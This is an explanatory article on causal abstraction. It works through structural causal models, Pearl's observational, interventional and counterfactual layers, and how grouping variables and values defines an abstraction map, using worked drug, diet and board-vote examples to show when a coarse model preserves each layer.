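# Layer-relative consistency of causal abstractions: preserving observational, interventional or counterfactual distributions

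## What are observational, interventional and counterfactual distributions?

Causal abstraction is the study of when a simple causal model correctly represents a more detailed model of the same system. For example, an economist may reason about gross domestic product instead of individual purchases, and a doctor may record "treated" instead of the dose and time of every pill. In AI research, the detailed model may be a neural network, and the simple model may be a proposed account of what the network computes.

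A simple model may give the right probabilities for what people observe but the wrong ones for what happens when somebody intervenes. It may also predict the effects of every intervention correctly and still be wrong about what would have happened to a particular patient under a different treatment. To state these differences exactly, we need a formalism in which all three kinds of probability come from one object. The usual choice is the structural causal model (SCM), which the computer scientist Judea Pearl did most to develop.

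### Structural causal models

An SCM has four parts, in the definition that Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) give in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*:

- a set **U** of exogenous variables, which are background factors whose values come from outside the model;
- a set **V** of endogenous variables, whose values the model itself determines;
- a set of functions, one for each endogenous variable, which computes that variable from some of the background factors and some of the other endogenous variables (its parents);
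- a probability distribution P(**U**) over the background factors.

The functions are deterministic, so all the randomness comes from P(**U**). In many applications, a particular setting **u** of the background factors represents an individual, such as a patient with everything about them that the model leaves implicit, and P(**U**) describes the population.

The models here are acyclic, meaning their functions can be ordered so that none depends on the output of a later one. Evaluating them in that order from a given **u** gives exactly one value for every endogenous variable. With feedback loops, the equations might have several solutions or none.

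An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions and P(**U**) unchanged. The potential outcome $Y_x(\mathbf{u})$ is the value that Y takes in this altered model for the individual **u**. If X would have had the value x anyway, the intervention changes nothing, so $Y_x(\mathbf{u})$ equals Y(**u**). Statisticians call this property "consistency", but it is unrelated to the consistency between two models in abstraction theory.

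Bareinboim and colleagues use a dice game to illustrate the difference between observing and intervening. Two dice are rolled, and the endogenous variables are their sum X and their difference Y. If we observe that the sum is 2, we know that the difference is 0, because both dice must show a one. The intervention do(X = 2) instead means announcing a sum of 2 whatever the dice show. This has no effect on the dice, so the probability of a zero difference stays at 1/6.

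### One formula for three layers

Pearl sorts causal questions into three layers, with the nicknames seeing, doing and imagining. What does a symptom tell us about a disease? If I take an aspirin, will my headache go? Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, define all three layers with one formula:

$$P(Y_x=y,\ Z_{x'}=z,\ \dots)=\int \mathbf{1}\big[\,Y_x(\mathbf{u})=y \ \text{ and }\ Z_{x'}(\mathbf{u})=z \ \text{ and }\ \dots\big]\,dP(\mathbf{u})$$

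Y and Z are endogenous variables, or sets of them, and may be the same variable. The subscripts x and x′ are the interventions under which Y and Z are evaluated, and the dots stand for any further terms. The bold **1** is an indicator, equal to 1 if everything inside the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Computing the left-hand side means running the model once under each intervention with the same individual **u**, repeating this for every **u**, and adding up the probabilities of those for which all the listed outcomes occur.

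Layer 3, the counterfactual layer, contains every distribution of this form. Layer 2, the interventional layer, contains those in which all the interventions (x, x′ and so on) are the same, so each needs only one altered model. These are also written as P(Y = y | do(X = x)). Layer 1, the observational layer, contains those with no intervention, where the model's functions are unchanged.

Each layer contains the one before it, because an observational distribution is an interventional one with an empty intervention, and an interventional distribution is a counterfactual one that involves only one altered model. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes moving from a higher layer to a lower one as a kind of projection, which discards information and needs no new assumptions. Moving up generally requires further assumptions.

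### A drug and a hidden common cause

A small model, trimmed down from a drug example by Xia and Bareinboim, has two endogenous variables: X is 1 if a patient takes the drug, and Y is 1 if the patient recovers. There are three independent background factors. W is 1 for patients from a wealthy background, who have better nutrition and care, and P(W = 1) = 0.5. The other two are sources of noise, with P(U_X = 1) = 0.2 and P(U_Y = 1) = 0.1. The functions are

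$$X \leftarrow W \oplus U_X, \qquad Y \leftarrow (X \wedge W) \oplus U_Y,$$

where ∧ means "and", and ⊕ ("exclusive or") gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. So wealthy patients mostly take the drug and poorer patients mostly do not. The drug makes a difference only in wealthy patients, and for one patient in ten the noise reverses the outcome. W affects both treatment and recovery, which makes it a shared cause, or confounder.

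The background factors have eight possible settings, so the integral becomes a sum over eight rows. $Y_0$ and $Y_1$ denote recovery under do(X = 0) and do(X = 1).

| Row | W | U_X | U_Y | X | Y | Y_0 | Y_1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
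| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |

**P(Y = 1 | X = 1)** is the probability of recovery among patients who chose to take the drug. Rows 3 to 6 have X = 1, and their probabilities total 0.50. Of these, rows 4 and 5 also have Y = 1, and their probabilities total 0.37. The probability of recovery is therefore 0.37/0.50 = 0.74, a Layer 1 quantity that one could estimate from hospital records.

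**P(Y_1 = 1) = 0.50** is the proportion of patients who would recover if everybody had to take the drug. Rows 2, 4, 5 and 7 have $Y_1 = 1$. This is a Layer 2 quantity, and a randomised trial would estimate it. It is lower than 0.74 because the patients who take the drug by choice are mostly the ones it works for. Only 26% of the patients who did not take it would have recovered if they had. Each group is half the population, so the overall rate is the average of 74% and 26%, which is 50%.

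The proportion of patients who would recover with the drug but not without it is **P(Y_0 = 0, Y_1 = 1) = 0.45**, from rows 5 and 7. This is a Layer 3 quantity because it involves the same patient's outcomes under two incompatible treatments. Tian and Pearl call it the probability of necessity and sufficiency in *Probabilities of Causation* (2013, originally 2000).

Confounding exaggerates a real benefit in this model, but it can also reverse the sign of an effect. In a medical example that Bareinboim and colleagues work through, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated patients. Yet 25% would survive if everybody were treated, and 40% if nobody were. The drug helps patients with a natural resistance to the disease and harms the rest. Doctors prescribe it mainly to patients with high blood pressure, and only resistant patients have high blood pressure in the example.

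Layer 3 also covers questions about individuals whose actual history is known, such as whether a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it. These patients are in rows 4 and 5 of the eight-row table, and only those in row 5 needed the drug, so the probability that the drug was necessary is 0.36/0.37, or about 97%. A second question is whether patients who went without the drug and did not recover (rows 1 and 7) would have recovered with it. The probability is 0.09/0.45, or one in five. Both calculations combine an actual outcome with an outcome under an intervention that did not take place. Bareinboim and colleagues point out, about a version of the second question in which the untreated patients died, that no conceivable experiment could sample from such a distribution directly, because patients who have died cannot be brought back and treated.

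Authors disagree about which layer contains one borderline quantity, the effect of treatment on the people who actually received it. Calculating this effect requires $P(Y_0 = 1 \mid X = 1)$, the recovery rate that the treated would have had without treatment. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places such quantities in Layer 3. The formula above implies the same classification, because $X$ comes from the unaltered model and $Y_0$ from an altered one. Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, put the effect on the treated in Layer 2 because it never pairs $Y_0$ with $Y_1$ for the same person. They note that this is a difference of convention and does not affect what one can estimate. The formula's convention is safer for comparing models because it gives "agreement on Layer 2" a fixed meaning.

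### Response types

The table has eight kinds of patient, but for the effect of X on Y many of the differences between them do not matter. Rows 1 and 3 differ in whether the patient takes the drug, and in both the patient fails to recover with or without it. What matters is the pair $(Y_0, Y_1)$, the patient's response type. Epidemiologists have used the idea at least since a paper by Greenland and Robins in 1986, with the outcome usually being a disease, so that their names for the types ("doomed", "immune") sound rather grim. For recovery, the four types and their shares in the drug model are:

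| Response type | (Y_0, Y_1) | Rows | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never recovers | (0, 0) | 1, 3 | 0.45 |
| Helped by the drug | (0, 1) | 5, 7 | 0.45 |
| Harmed by the drug | (1, 0) | 6, 8 | 0.05 |
| Recovers either way | (1, 1) | 2, 4 | 0.05 |

The same argument applies to more complicated examples. Balke and Pearl (2013) observe in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, originally a 1994 paper, that a variable may have any number of background factors, however complicated. For any fixed setting of these factors, Y is a function of X, and there are only four such functions if both variables are binary. One can therefore sort the settings into four classes, one for each function, and replace the whole background of Y with a single four-valued variable. If X and Y have a common cause, one also has to track how this variable depends on X's own background.

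Response types make the difference between Layers 2 and 3 easy to see. Layer 2 gives the distribution of $Y_0$ and the distribution of $Y_1$, each separately. In terms of types, it gives two sums:

- P(Y_1 = 1) = helped + recovers either way = 0.50
- P(Y_0 = 1) = harmed + recovers either way = 0.10

The four shares also add up to 1, which gives three equations for four unknowns and leaves one degree of freedom. The share of patients whom the drug harms could be anything from 0 to 0.10, and the share whom it helps is always 0.40 larger, so it lies between 0.40 and 0.50. Tian and Pearl's general bounds give the same interval, and their tighter bounds, which also use the observational probabilities, do not narrow it in this model. Layer 3 contains the joint distribution of $Y_0$ and $Y_1$, which gives all four shares.

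Even a randomised trial with unlimited patients cannot identify the joint distribution of the potential outcomes, because each patient is in only one arm. Wu and Wang note that randomisation identifies the marginal distributions, and that identifying the joint distribution requires an additional assumption. One such assumption is that the drug harms nobody, in which case the share of patients it helps would equal the average effect, 0.40. That assumption is false in this model.

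Balke and Pearl illustrate what is missing with an example about a party. Bob does what Ann does 90% of the time, whether she comes or stays away. Tonight neither is there. Would Bob have come if Ann had? If he misses the parties she attends because he is sometimes ill or busy, the answer is 90%. But if the exceptions are evenings when he is angry with Ann and does the opposite of whatever she does, the answer is 100%, because an angry Bob would have come tonight, so he must not be angry. The two cases have the same conditional probabilities but different mixes of response types.

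This account assumes that every individual has a definite response type. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) explains that Pearl's approach depends on this assumption because it takes some deterministic SCM to be the truth, so counterfactual probabilities always exist, even where nobody can learn them. Some statisticians and philosophers doubt this, because if a patient's recovery involves real chance, there may be no fact about what would have happened under the other treatment. The doubt is serious for patients but much weaker for a system whose functions can be written down in full, since one can rerun those functions with the same background and a different X.

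### Two models of one system

Now suppose the drug comes in two doses, a month apart. A detailed, low-level model $\mathcal{M}_L$ might have variables A and B for the doses, R for wealth, and Y for recovery. A coarser, high-level model $\mathcal{M}_H$ might have only treatment X and recovery Y. Each is a complete SCM with its own background factors, functions, and three layers.

Two SCMs with the same variables can be compared directly. For instance, they agree on Layer 2 if they give the same probability to every outcome under every intervention. This test can't be applied to $\mathcal{M}_L$ and $\mathcal{M}_H$ because their variables differ. The low-level model assigns a probability to recovery under do(A = 1, B = 0), the first dose without the second, but the high-level model has no A or B. Likewise, the high-level model's do(X = 1) is meaningless in the low-level model. Xia and Bareinboim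 conclude that comparing distributions over different sets of variables is not well defined without a function τ, the abstraction map, which takes each setting of the low-level variables to a setting of the high-level ones.

Whether a coarse model agrees with a detailed one always depends on the map τ. One researcher may count a patient as treated only after both doses, while another counts a patient as treated after any dose. They would match the same high-level probability, P(Y_1 = 1), with different low-level interventions, and might well reach opposite conclusions about whether the same two models agree.

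A map between two models does not guarantee that interventions have the same effects in both. Xia and Bareinboim give an example in which both models have only the variables X and Y, and the map is the identity function, so every value corresponds to itself. Y is an input to the function for X in the low-level model, while X is an input to the function for Y in the high-level model. Intervening on X therefore does not affect Y in the low-level model but can change it in the high-level one.

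## How do groupings of variables and values define an abstraction map?

Xia and Bareinboim build the abstraction map τ from two groupings. An intervariable clustering sorts the low-level variables into groups, and each group becomes one high-level variable. An intravariable clustering then sorts the values that each group can take into sets, and each set becomes one high-level value. They restrict τ in this way because, although it could in principle be any function from low-level settings to high-level ones, a function that scrambles the variables would leave it unclear which low-level intervention corresponds to do(X = 1).

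The main example is a study of diet and body weight. Researchers record which restaurant a customer visits (R), which dish the customer orders (D), the grams of carbohydrate (C), fat (F) and protein (P) in the dish, and the customer's body mass index, or BMI (B). A food scientist believes that the nutrients affect BMI only through their calories, so she wants a model whose only variables are dish, calories and BMI.

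### Grouping the variables

Formally, an intervariable clustering of a set of variables **V** is a partition of a subset of **V**. The groups in a partition never overlap. They only have to cover a subset, so some variables may belong to no group, and these disappear from the high-level model. The food scientist's clustering is

$$\mathbb{C}=\big\{\{D\},\ \{C,F,P\},\ \{B\}\big\}.$$

Dish and BMI each form a group of one, the three nutrients become a single variable Z (calories), and the restaurant drops out.

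Dropping a variable from the model leaves its real-world influence in place. In the version of this study that Xia and Bareinboim simulate, the restaurant (R) influences the choice of dish, and one background factor affects both the choice of restaurant and the customer's BMI. When R is dropped from the model, that factor still affects the dish through the restaurant, so dish and BMI now have a hidden common cause. A researcher can adjust for R directly only if the model includes it.

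The groups also have to respect the order of causes. A clustering is admissible if no chain of causes leaves a group and later comes back to it. More exactly, for any variable V in a group, no descendant of V outside the group may be an ancestor of a variable inside it. (The descendants of V are the variables it affects, directly or through others, and its ancestors are the variables that affect it.)

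Grouping variables can create a cycle in the high-level graph even when the low-level graph has none. For example, in the chain A → B → C, A could be a heater's morning setting, B the room temperature at noon, and C the heater's afternoon setting, which a thermostat determines from B. Grouping A with C gives a high-level variable, "heating". Heating affects temperature because A affects B, and temperature affects heating because B affects C. An acyclic SCM cannot represent this cycle.

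Keeping A and C in separate groups avoids the cycle. Making the groups coarser also works, but Xia and Bareinboim prove that this requires merging all groups that lie on a common cycle. In the heater example, that leaves a single variable containing A, B and C. Dropping B is a borderline case. There is no cycle because only one group remains, but B is still a descendant of A and an ancestor of C, which the definition forbids if read literally.

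Some papers do not require admissibility. *Note on the identification of total effect in Cluster-DAGs with cycles* (2025) allows cycles among the groups as long as the underlying low-level graph is acyclic, and *Relaxing partition admissibility in Cluster-DAGs* (2025) proposes a causal calculus for arbitrary groupings of variables. Xia and Bareinboim assume admissibility because they want the high-level model to be an ordinary acyclic SCM.

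### Grouping the values

The three nutrients now form one variable, but its values are still triples (c, f, p), one for every possible combination of grams. An intravariable clustering partitions these joint values, and it does so separately for each group of variables. The food scientist counts 4 calories for a gram of carbohydrate or protein and 9 for a gram of fat. She puts two triples in the same set exactly when

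$$4c_1+9f_1+4p_1 = 4c_2+9f_2+4p_2.$$

The first two rows of this table are Xia and Bareinboim's own example of a merger, and the next two show a merger with more realistic meals.

| Carbohydrate (g) | Fat (g) | Protein (g) | Calories (Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| 50 | 20 | 30 | 500 |
| 5 | 40 | 30 | 500 |
| 80 | 70 | 40 | 1,110 |

One of the two 500-calorie meals has 45 grams more carbohydrate, and the other has 20 grams more fat. Each difference amounts to 180 calories, so the two meals are the same in the high-level model.

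The definition does not guarantee that this merger preserves the relevant causal information. If fat and carbohydrate affect BMI differently at equal calories, the merger loses that difference. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) warns that merging too many values can lose information in this way. Whether merged values are causally interchangeable depends on the low-level model's functions, which are not part of the clustering.

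The same group of variables can have many different intravariable clusterings. For a computer experiment on the nutrition study, Xia and Bareinboim use a much coarser clustering, in which Z is 1 for a meal with at least 1,080 calories and 0 otherwise. The first four meals in the table then have the value 0, and the last has the value 1.

### Assembling the map

A constructive abstraction function is a map τ that fits both clusterings. Xia and Bareinboim's definition has three requirements:

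1. The high-level variables correspond one-to-one to the groups in the intervariable clustering.
2. The values of each high-level variable correspond one-to-one to the sets in the partition of that group's joint values.
3. τ consists of one sub-map per group, and each sub-map takes a joint value of its group to the high-level value whose set contains it.

In the nutrition study this gives

$$\tau(r,d,c,f,p,b)=\big(\tau_D(d),\ \tau_Z(c,f,p),\ \tau_B(b)\big)=(d,\ 4c+9f+4p,\ b).$$

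Suppose a customer with a BMI of 32 visits restaurant 7 and orders dish 24, which contains 50 grams of carbohydrate, 20 of fat and 30 of protein. The map takes this record to (24, 500, 32). The result would be the same if the restaurant were different, or if the nutrients were 5, 40 and 30 grams.

The two clusterings determine τ except for the choice of names. The number 500, for example, is a label for a set of triples, and any other label would work as long as no other set had it. So a researcher defending a particular abstraction map has to defend the clusterings.

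*Causal Abstraction* (2023) builds the same kind of map from three operations on a causal model. Marginalisation removes variables and links their parents directly to their children, variable merge turns each group of variables into one, and value merge does the same for values. In the nutrition study, these operations remove R, merge C, F and P, and then merge triples of their values with equal calories.

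These operations change a whole model, functions included, whereas Xia and Bareinboim's τ relates only the settings of the variables. (The computer scientists Beckers and Halpern also use the word "constructive", but for a relation between whole models.)

### What each grouping decides

The intervariable clustering determines which interventions the high-level model can express. For an intervention on one or more whole groups, applying τ to the values it sets gives the high-level intervention. For example, do(C = 50, F = 20, P = 30) becomes do(Z = 500). But do(C = 50) alone has no counterpart, because it leaves fat and protein to vary with the dish, whereas do(Z = 500) corresponds to low-level interventions that fix all three nutrients.

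Losing an intervention of this sort can matter, as another of Xia and Bareinboim's examples shows. An economist studies whether a government policy prevents recessions. She groups consumption, investment, government spending, exports and imports, all measured as changes from the previous year, into one variable, the change in gross domestic product (GDP), which is the sum of the first four minus imports. Within the group, each extra dollar of government spending lowers consumption by 20 cents, and each one-dollar drop in consumption lowers imports by 20 cents.

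Suppose the government spends an extra $10 billion. Consumption falls by $2 billion and imports by $0.4 billion, so GDP rises by 10 − 2 + 0.4 = $8.4 billion. We can compute this change with the low-level model. The high-level model cannot represent the spending increase, because it has no variable for government spending and omits the causal links inside the group.

This can happen even when the map merges no values. In an experiment with coloured images of handwritten digits, Xia and Bareinboim group all the pixel data (3 colour channels of 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers) into one variable, the image. Each distinct image keeps its own value, so the high-level value determines every pixel. But no high-level intervention corresponds to setting a single pixel while leaving the rest of the image free to vary, because every high-level intervention on the image fixes all of it.

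The intravariable clustering determines which low-level settings, and therefore which interventions, count as the same. It can also be used alone, on a group with only one variable. In their nutrition experiment, Xia and Bareinboim reduce BMI to a binary variable that equals 1 when BMI is at least 25, and they sort 32 dishes into 16 healthy and 16 unhealthy ones. Every intervention on the dish still has a high-level counterpart, but serving dish 17 and serving dish 30 both become "serve something unhealthy".

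The two researchers who disagreed about whether a single dose of the drug counts as treatment use the same intervariable clustering. They differ only in how they partition the joint values of the two doses. Two yes-or-no doses have four joint values, which can be partitioned in 15 ways, so the same group could become any of 15 treatment variables, including the useless one that merges all four values.

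### How coarse should the groups be?

The questions a study has to answer limit how coarsely its variables can be grouped. If researchers want to know how a drug affects recovery, they cannot group recovery with blood pressure, because every high-level statement about recovery would then also be about blood pressure. Under Xia and Bareinboim's general rule, two variables may share a group only if each set of variables that the questions treat as joint outcomes or joint intervention targets contains both of them or neither.

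Groups can also be too small, because a very detailed description may contain relationships that are not causal in any useful sense. For instance, two bonded atoms affect each other's behaviour, but it would be odd to call either the cause of the other. Variables related in this way have to go in the same group, which keeps the relationship out of the high-level model.

Xia and Bareinboim illustrate both limits with photographs of people with moustaches. The low-level variables include a person's age and gender, some individual moustache hairs, the atoms of another hair, and the pixels of the photograph. The atoms have to be merged into a hair and the pixels into an image. All the hairs can then be merged into a single "moustache" variable, because none of the questions in this example involve intervening on some hairs without the others. Moustache and age have to stay separate, because one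 of the questions is how the photograph would change if the person's age were different and the moustache were free to change as a result.

Between these limits, Xia and Bareinboim recommend the coarsest admissible grouping that still lets us answer the questions from the available data. More than one grouping may qualify.

### Constitution, not causation

Carbohydrate, fat and protein make up a meal's calories, or "constitute" them in Xia and Bareinboim's term. They do not cause the calories in the way that a meal may cause weight gain, so τ is not a causal arrow from the nutrients to the calories. In their example of a traffic accident, the molecules of the car do not cause the car, though the car can cause Bob's injury.

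The difference shows up under intervention. If calories were an effect of the nutrients within a single SCM, one could replace the function for Z with a constant and leave its causes alone. Then do(Z = 500) would be possible for a plate that holds only 5 grams of carbohydrate, but such a plate cannot contain 500 calories. Changing the calories requires changing at least one of the nutrients, and adding 10 grams of fat adds 90 calories without any further process.

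This is why the two sets of variables belong to two separate models, with τ between them, and why τ has no background factors of its own. The calorie count of a given triple is the same for every customer, whereas the effect of a dish on BMI may vary between customers.

### Maps that are not constructive

Some perfectly sensible summaries do not fit the definition. In another of Xia and Bareinboim's examples, a company's board consists of the chief executive, Alice, and two vice presidents, Bob and Charlie. Each votes for a proposal (+1), votes against it (−1) or abstains (0), which gives three low-level variables, A, B and C. Somebody summarises the votes with two high-level variables:

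- X is the majority position, meaning the sign of A + B + C (or 0 if the sum is 0).
- Z gives priority to the chief executive. It equals Alice's vote unless she abstains, in which case it is the sign of B + C (or 0 if that sum is 0).

If Alice votes for a proposal and both vice presidents vote against it, then X = −1 and Z = +1. The map is well defined and both variables are meaningful, but each depends on all three votes, so Alice's vote would have to be in both X's group and Z's group. Groups in a partition cannot overlap, so no choice of clusterings produces this map.

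The summary works well as a description of how the board voted, but the high-level intervention do(Z = +1) has no definite meaning for the votes and no definite effect on X. Different interventions on the votes can force Z to be +1. One is to compel Alice to vote in favour, which leaves X at −1, 0 or +1, depending on the other two votes. Another is to make Alice abstain and both vice presidents vote in favour, which forces X to be +1 as well.

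Some high-level interventions are impossible to carry out. Z is 0 only if Alice abstains and the other two votes cancel out, but then all three votes add up to 0, so X must be 0 too. No set of votes therefore corresponds to do(X = +1, Z = 0), and only seven of the nine combinations of X and Z can occur. A constructive abstraction function does not have this problem because its groups share no variables. One can pick a low-level setting for each group independently, so every combination of high-level values corresponds to at least one low-level setting.

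*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) likewise requires a "disjoint" alignment of variables in its definition of constructive abstraction. Definitions that allow more general maps need another way to match interventions. Xia and Bareinboim note that earlier work does this with a second map from low-level interventions to high-level ones.

For the board, they suggest putting all three votes in one group. The resulting variable could have seven values, one for each pair (X, Z) that can occur. A researcher could then study how the board's overall position affects the company, but could no longer ask what the majority position would have been if somebody had set Z to a different value.

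## What does it mean for an abstraction to preserve only one layer?

A high-level model preserves a layer if it gives the same probability as the low-level model for every query in that layer that can be stated in both models. To use this definition, we need to know which low-level queries have a high-level counterpart and when the two agree.

### Which queries translate

Xia and Bareinboim require both the outcomes in a query and the variables it intervenes on to come in whole groups. In the diet study, P(C = 5), the probability that a dish contains 5 grams of carbohydrate, has no counterpart in the abstract model because carbohydrate is only part of the group that became calories. P(B = 32 | do(C = 50)) has no counterpart either, because it intervenes on carbohydrate alone, even though its outcome, BMI, is a whole group.

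To have a high-level counterpart, a query about outcomes must also cover all the low-level values that τ merges into one high-level value. P(C = 5, F = 0, P = 0) is a probability over a whole group, but it has no counterpart because it covers only one of the six meals in whole grams that have 20 calories. Another is a meal with 5 grams of protein and nothing else. The high-level probability P(Z = 20) corresponds to the sum of the probabilities of all six.

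We do not sum over interventions in this way, because an intervention sets particular values and has no probability of its own. Setting the nutrients to (5, 0, 0) and setting them to (0, 0, 5) both translate to do(Z = 20). Asking about BMI under each intervention gives two low-level queries with the same high-level counterpart.

Every high-level intervention still has at least one low-level counterpart, so each can be compared. But the whole-group rule excludes a few low-level interventions that seem to have an obvious high-level counterpart. Suppose a patient counts as treated (X = 1) only after both doses of a drug, A and B. Withholding the first dose, do(A = 0), then guarantees X = 0 whether or not the patient gets the second. The rule excludes do(A = 0) because it sets only one of the two variables in the group. Xia and Bareinboim call such cases contrived and consider it harmless to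 omit them, since do(X = 0) already has other low-level counterparts.

### Q-τ consistency and the three layers

Let $P_L$ and $P_H$ be the probabilities that the low-level and high-level models give. Let $\mathbf{Y}_L$ be a list of low-level outcomes, each under its own intervention, and let $\mathbf{Y}_H$ be the list we get by applying τ to the outcomes and to the interventions. A high-level model is Q-τ consistent with a low-level model, for the query Q on the left-hand side, if

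$$\sum_{\mathbf{y}_L:\ \tau(\mathbf{y}_L)=\mathbf{y}_H} P_L(\mathbf{Y}_L=\mathbf{y}_L)\;=\;P_H(\mathbf{Y}_H=\mathbf{y}_H).$$

The sum runs over all low-level values that τ maps to the high-level value $\mathbf{y}_H$. The right-hand side is the high-level counterpart, τ(Q). *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* uses the same definition.

As $\mathbf{y}_H$ varies, the left-hand side gives the pushforward of the low-level distribution through τ. We could estimate it by repeatedly drawing an individual **u**, running the low-level model under each intervention in the query, applying τ to the outcomes, and recording the result. After many draws, the frequencies of the results approximate the pushforward. The equation requires the high-level model to produce the same probabilities from its own functions and background factors, which need not resemble those of the low-level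 model.

The three layer-relative definitions differ only in which queries have to satisfy the equation:

- L1-τ consistency covers every translatable query without an intervention.
- L2-τ consistency covers every translatable query in which all the outcomes occur under the same intervention, which may be empty.
- L3-τ consistency covers every translatable query, including those that combine one individual's outcomes under different interventions.

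Because each layer contains the one before it, a model that satisfies the equation for every query in one layer also satisfies it for every query in the layers below. So L3-τ consistency implies L2-τ consistency, which implies L1-τ consistency, and a single wrong observational probability rules out all three.

Translation can never move a query to a higher layer, because τ sends identical interventions to identical interventions, but it can move one to a lower layer. For example, the share of patients who would recover with only the first dose but not without any dose is a Layer 3 query, because it combines two interventions, do(A = 1, B = 0) and do(A = 0, B = 0). Both translate to do(X = 0), so the translated query is the probability that the same patient both recovers and fails to recover under do(X = 0), which is zero. L3-τ consistency therefore requires the original share to be zero too.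 L2-τ consistency requires only that the two interventions have the same overall recovery rate.

### The two-dose drug

Agreement on a lower layer doesn't imply agreement on a higher one. Xia and Bareinboim show this with a fuller version of the drug model from the first section. The low-level variables are wealth R, the two doses A and B, and recovery Y:

$$\begin{aligned}
R &\leftarrow U_{RY}\\
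A &\leftarrow R \oplus U_A\\
B &\leftarrow (R \wedge A)\oplus U_B\\
Y &\leftarrow (A\wedge B\wedge U_{RY})\oplus U_Y
\end{aligned}$$

The four background factors are independent. U_RY is 1 for half of all patients, U_A and U_B are each 1 with probability 0.2, and U_Y is 1 with probability 0.1. U_RY is a patient's socioeconomic background, which determines both wealth and whether the full treatment works.

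A wealthy patient takes the first dose with probability 0.8 and, having taken it, takes the second with probability 0.8. So 64% of wealthy patients complete the treatment. A poorer patient takes each dose with probability 0.2, so only 4% complete it. This gives four kinds of patient:

| Background | Both doses? | Share of all patients | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy | Yes | 0.32 | 90% |
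| Wealthy | No | 0.18 | 10% |
| Poorer | Yes | 0.02 | 10% |
| Poorer | No | 0.48 | 10% |

The researchers decide that wealth is irrelevant and drop R. They group the two doses into one treatment variable X, which is 1 only if the patient takes both. Their high-level model has three independent background factors:

$$X\leftarrow U_X,\qquad Y\leftarrow \begin{cases}U_{Y0} & \text{if } X=0\\ U_{Y1} & \text{if } X=1\end{cases}$$

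with P(U_X = 1) = 0.34, P(U_Y0 = 1) = 0.1 and P(U_Y1 = 1) ≈ 0.853. In this model, 34% of patients complete the treatment. Of these, 85.3% recover, compared with 10% of the rest.

To check Layer 1, we add up the low-level probabilities that τ merges. An untreated patient who recovers (X = 0, Y = 1) may be wealthy or poorer, and may have taken neither dose, only the first or only the second. The probabilities of these six combinations add up to 0.066. Doing the same for the other joint outcomes gives this comparison:

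| Outcome | Sum in the low-level model | High-level model |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0, Y = 0 | 0.594 | 0.66 × 0.9 = 0.594 |
| X = 0, Y = 1 | 0.066 | 0.66 × 0.1 = 0.066 |
| X = 1, Y = 0 | 0.050 | 0.34 × 0.147 = 0.050 |
| X = 1, Y = 1 | 0.290 | 0.34 × 0.853 = 0.290 |

Every other observational probability about X and Y is a sum or ratio of these four, so the high-level model is L1-τ consistent. Queries about wealth have no counterpart in the high-level model, which omits R, so they do not affect its consistency.

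On Layer 2, the two models disagree about one intervention:

| High-level intervention | Low-level counterpart | Probability compared | Low-level | High-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| do(X = 0) | Any assignment other than both doses | Y = 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| do(X = 1) | do(A = 1, B = 1) | Y = 1 | 0.50 | 0.853 |
| do(Y = 0) or do(Y = 1) | The same | X = 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

If everybody had to take both doses, half of all patients would recover. The high-level model predicts 85.3%, so it is not L2-τ consistent. It puts the benefit of full treatment at about 75 percentage points, but the true benefit is 40.

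### The missing common cause

In the high-level model, U_X is independent of U_Y1, so patients who complete the treatment are no different from anybody else, and P(Y_1 = 1) must equal P(Y = 1 | X = 1). Xia and Bareinboim describe this as equating correlation with causation.

In the low-level model, the patients who complete the treatment are unusual. Wealthy patients make up 0.32/0.34, or about 94%, of them, but only half of the population. The two recovery rates average the same two numbers with different weights:

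- among patients who complete the treatment: 0.94 × 0.9 + 0.06 × 0.1 ≈ 0.85
- among all patients: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50

In the first section's single-dose example, wealthy patients were 80% of those who took the drug, and the observed recovery rate was 74%. Wealthy patients make up an even larger share of those who take two doses, which makes the drug look even better.

Keeping wealth in the high-level model fixes the problem. If R is a group of its own, the high-level variables are R, X and Y, and we can calculate the effect of treatment separately for wealthy and poorer patients. We then weight the results by each group's share of the population:

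$$P(Y_1=1)=\sum_r P(Y=1\mid R=r,\,X=1)\,P(R=r)=0.1\times 0.5+0.9\times 0.5=0.5.$$

Xia and Bareinboim construct a model with these three variables that gives the correct 0.5. Its other interventional probabilities are also correct.

The researchers' mistake is to drop R's influence along with the variable itself. A model with only X and Y can still give 0.5 if the two share a background factor that plays the role of U_RY.

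Layer 1 agreement could not have revealed this error. Observational data on X and Y show that 29% of all patients complete the treatment and recover. They do not show how many of the 66% who did not complete it would have recovered if they had. That could be anywhere from none to all of them, so P(Y_1 = 1) could be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.95. Xia and Bareinboim construct a model at each end of this range, and both are L1-τ consistent. The same observational probabilities even fit a model in which recovery causes treatment. Forcing patients to complete the treatment would then have no effect on recovery, and P(Y_1 = 1) would be 0.356, the overall recovery rate in the records.

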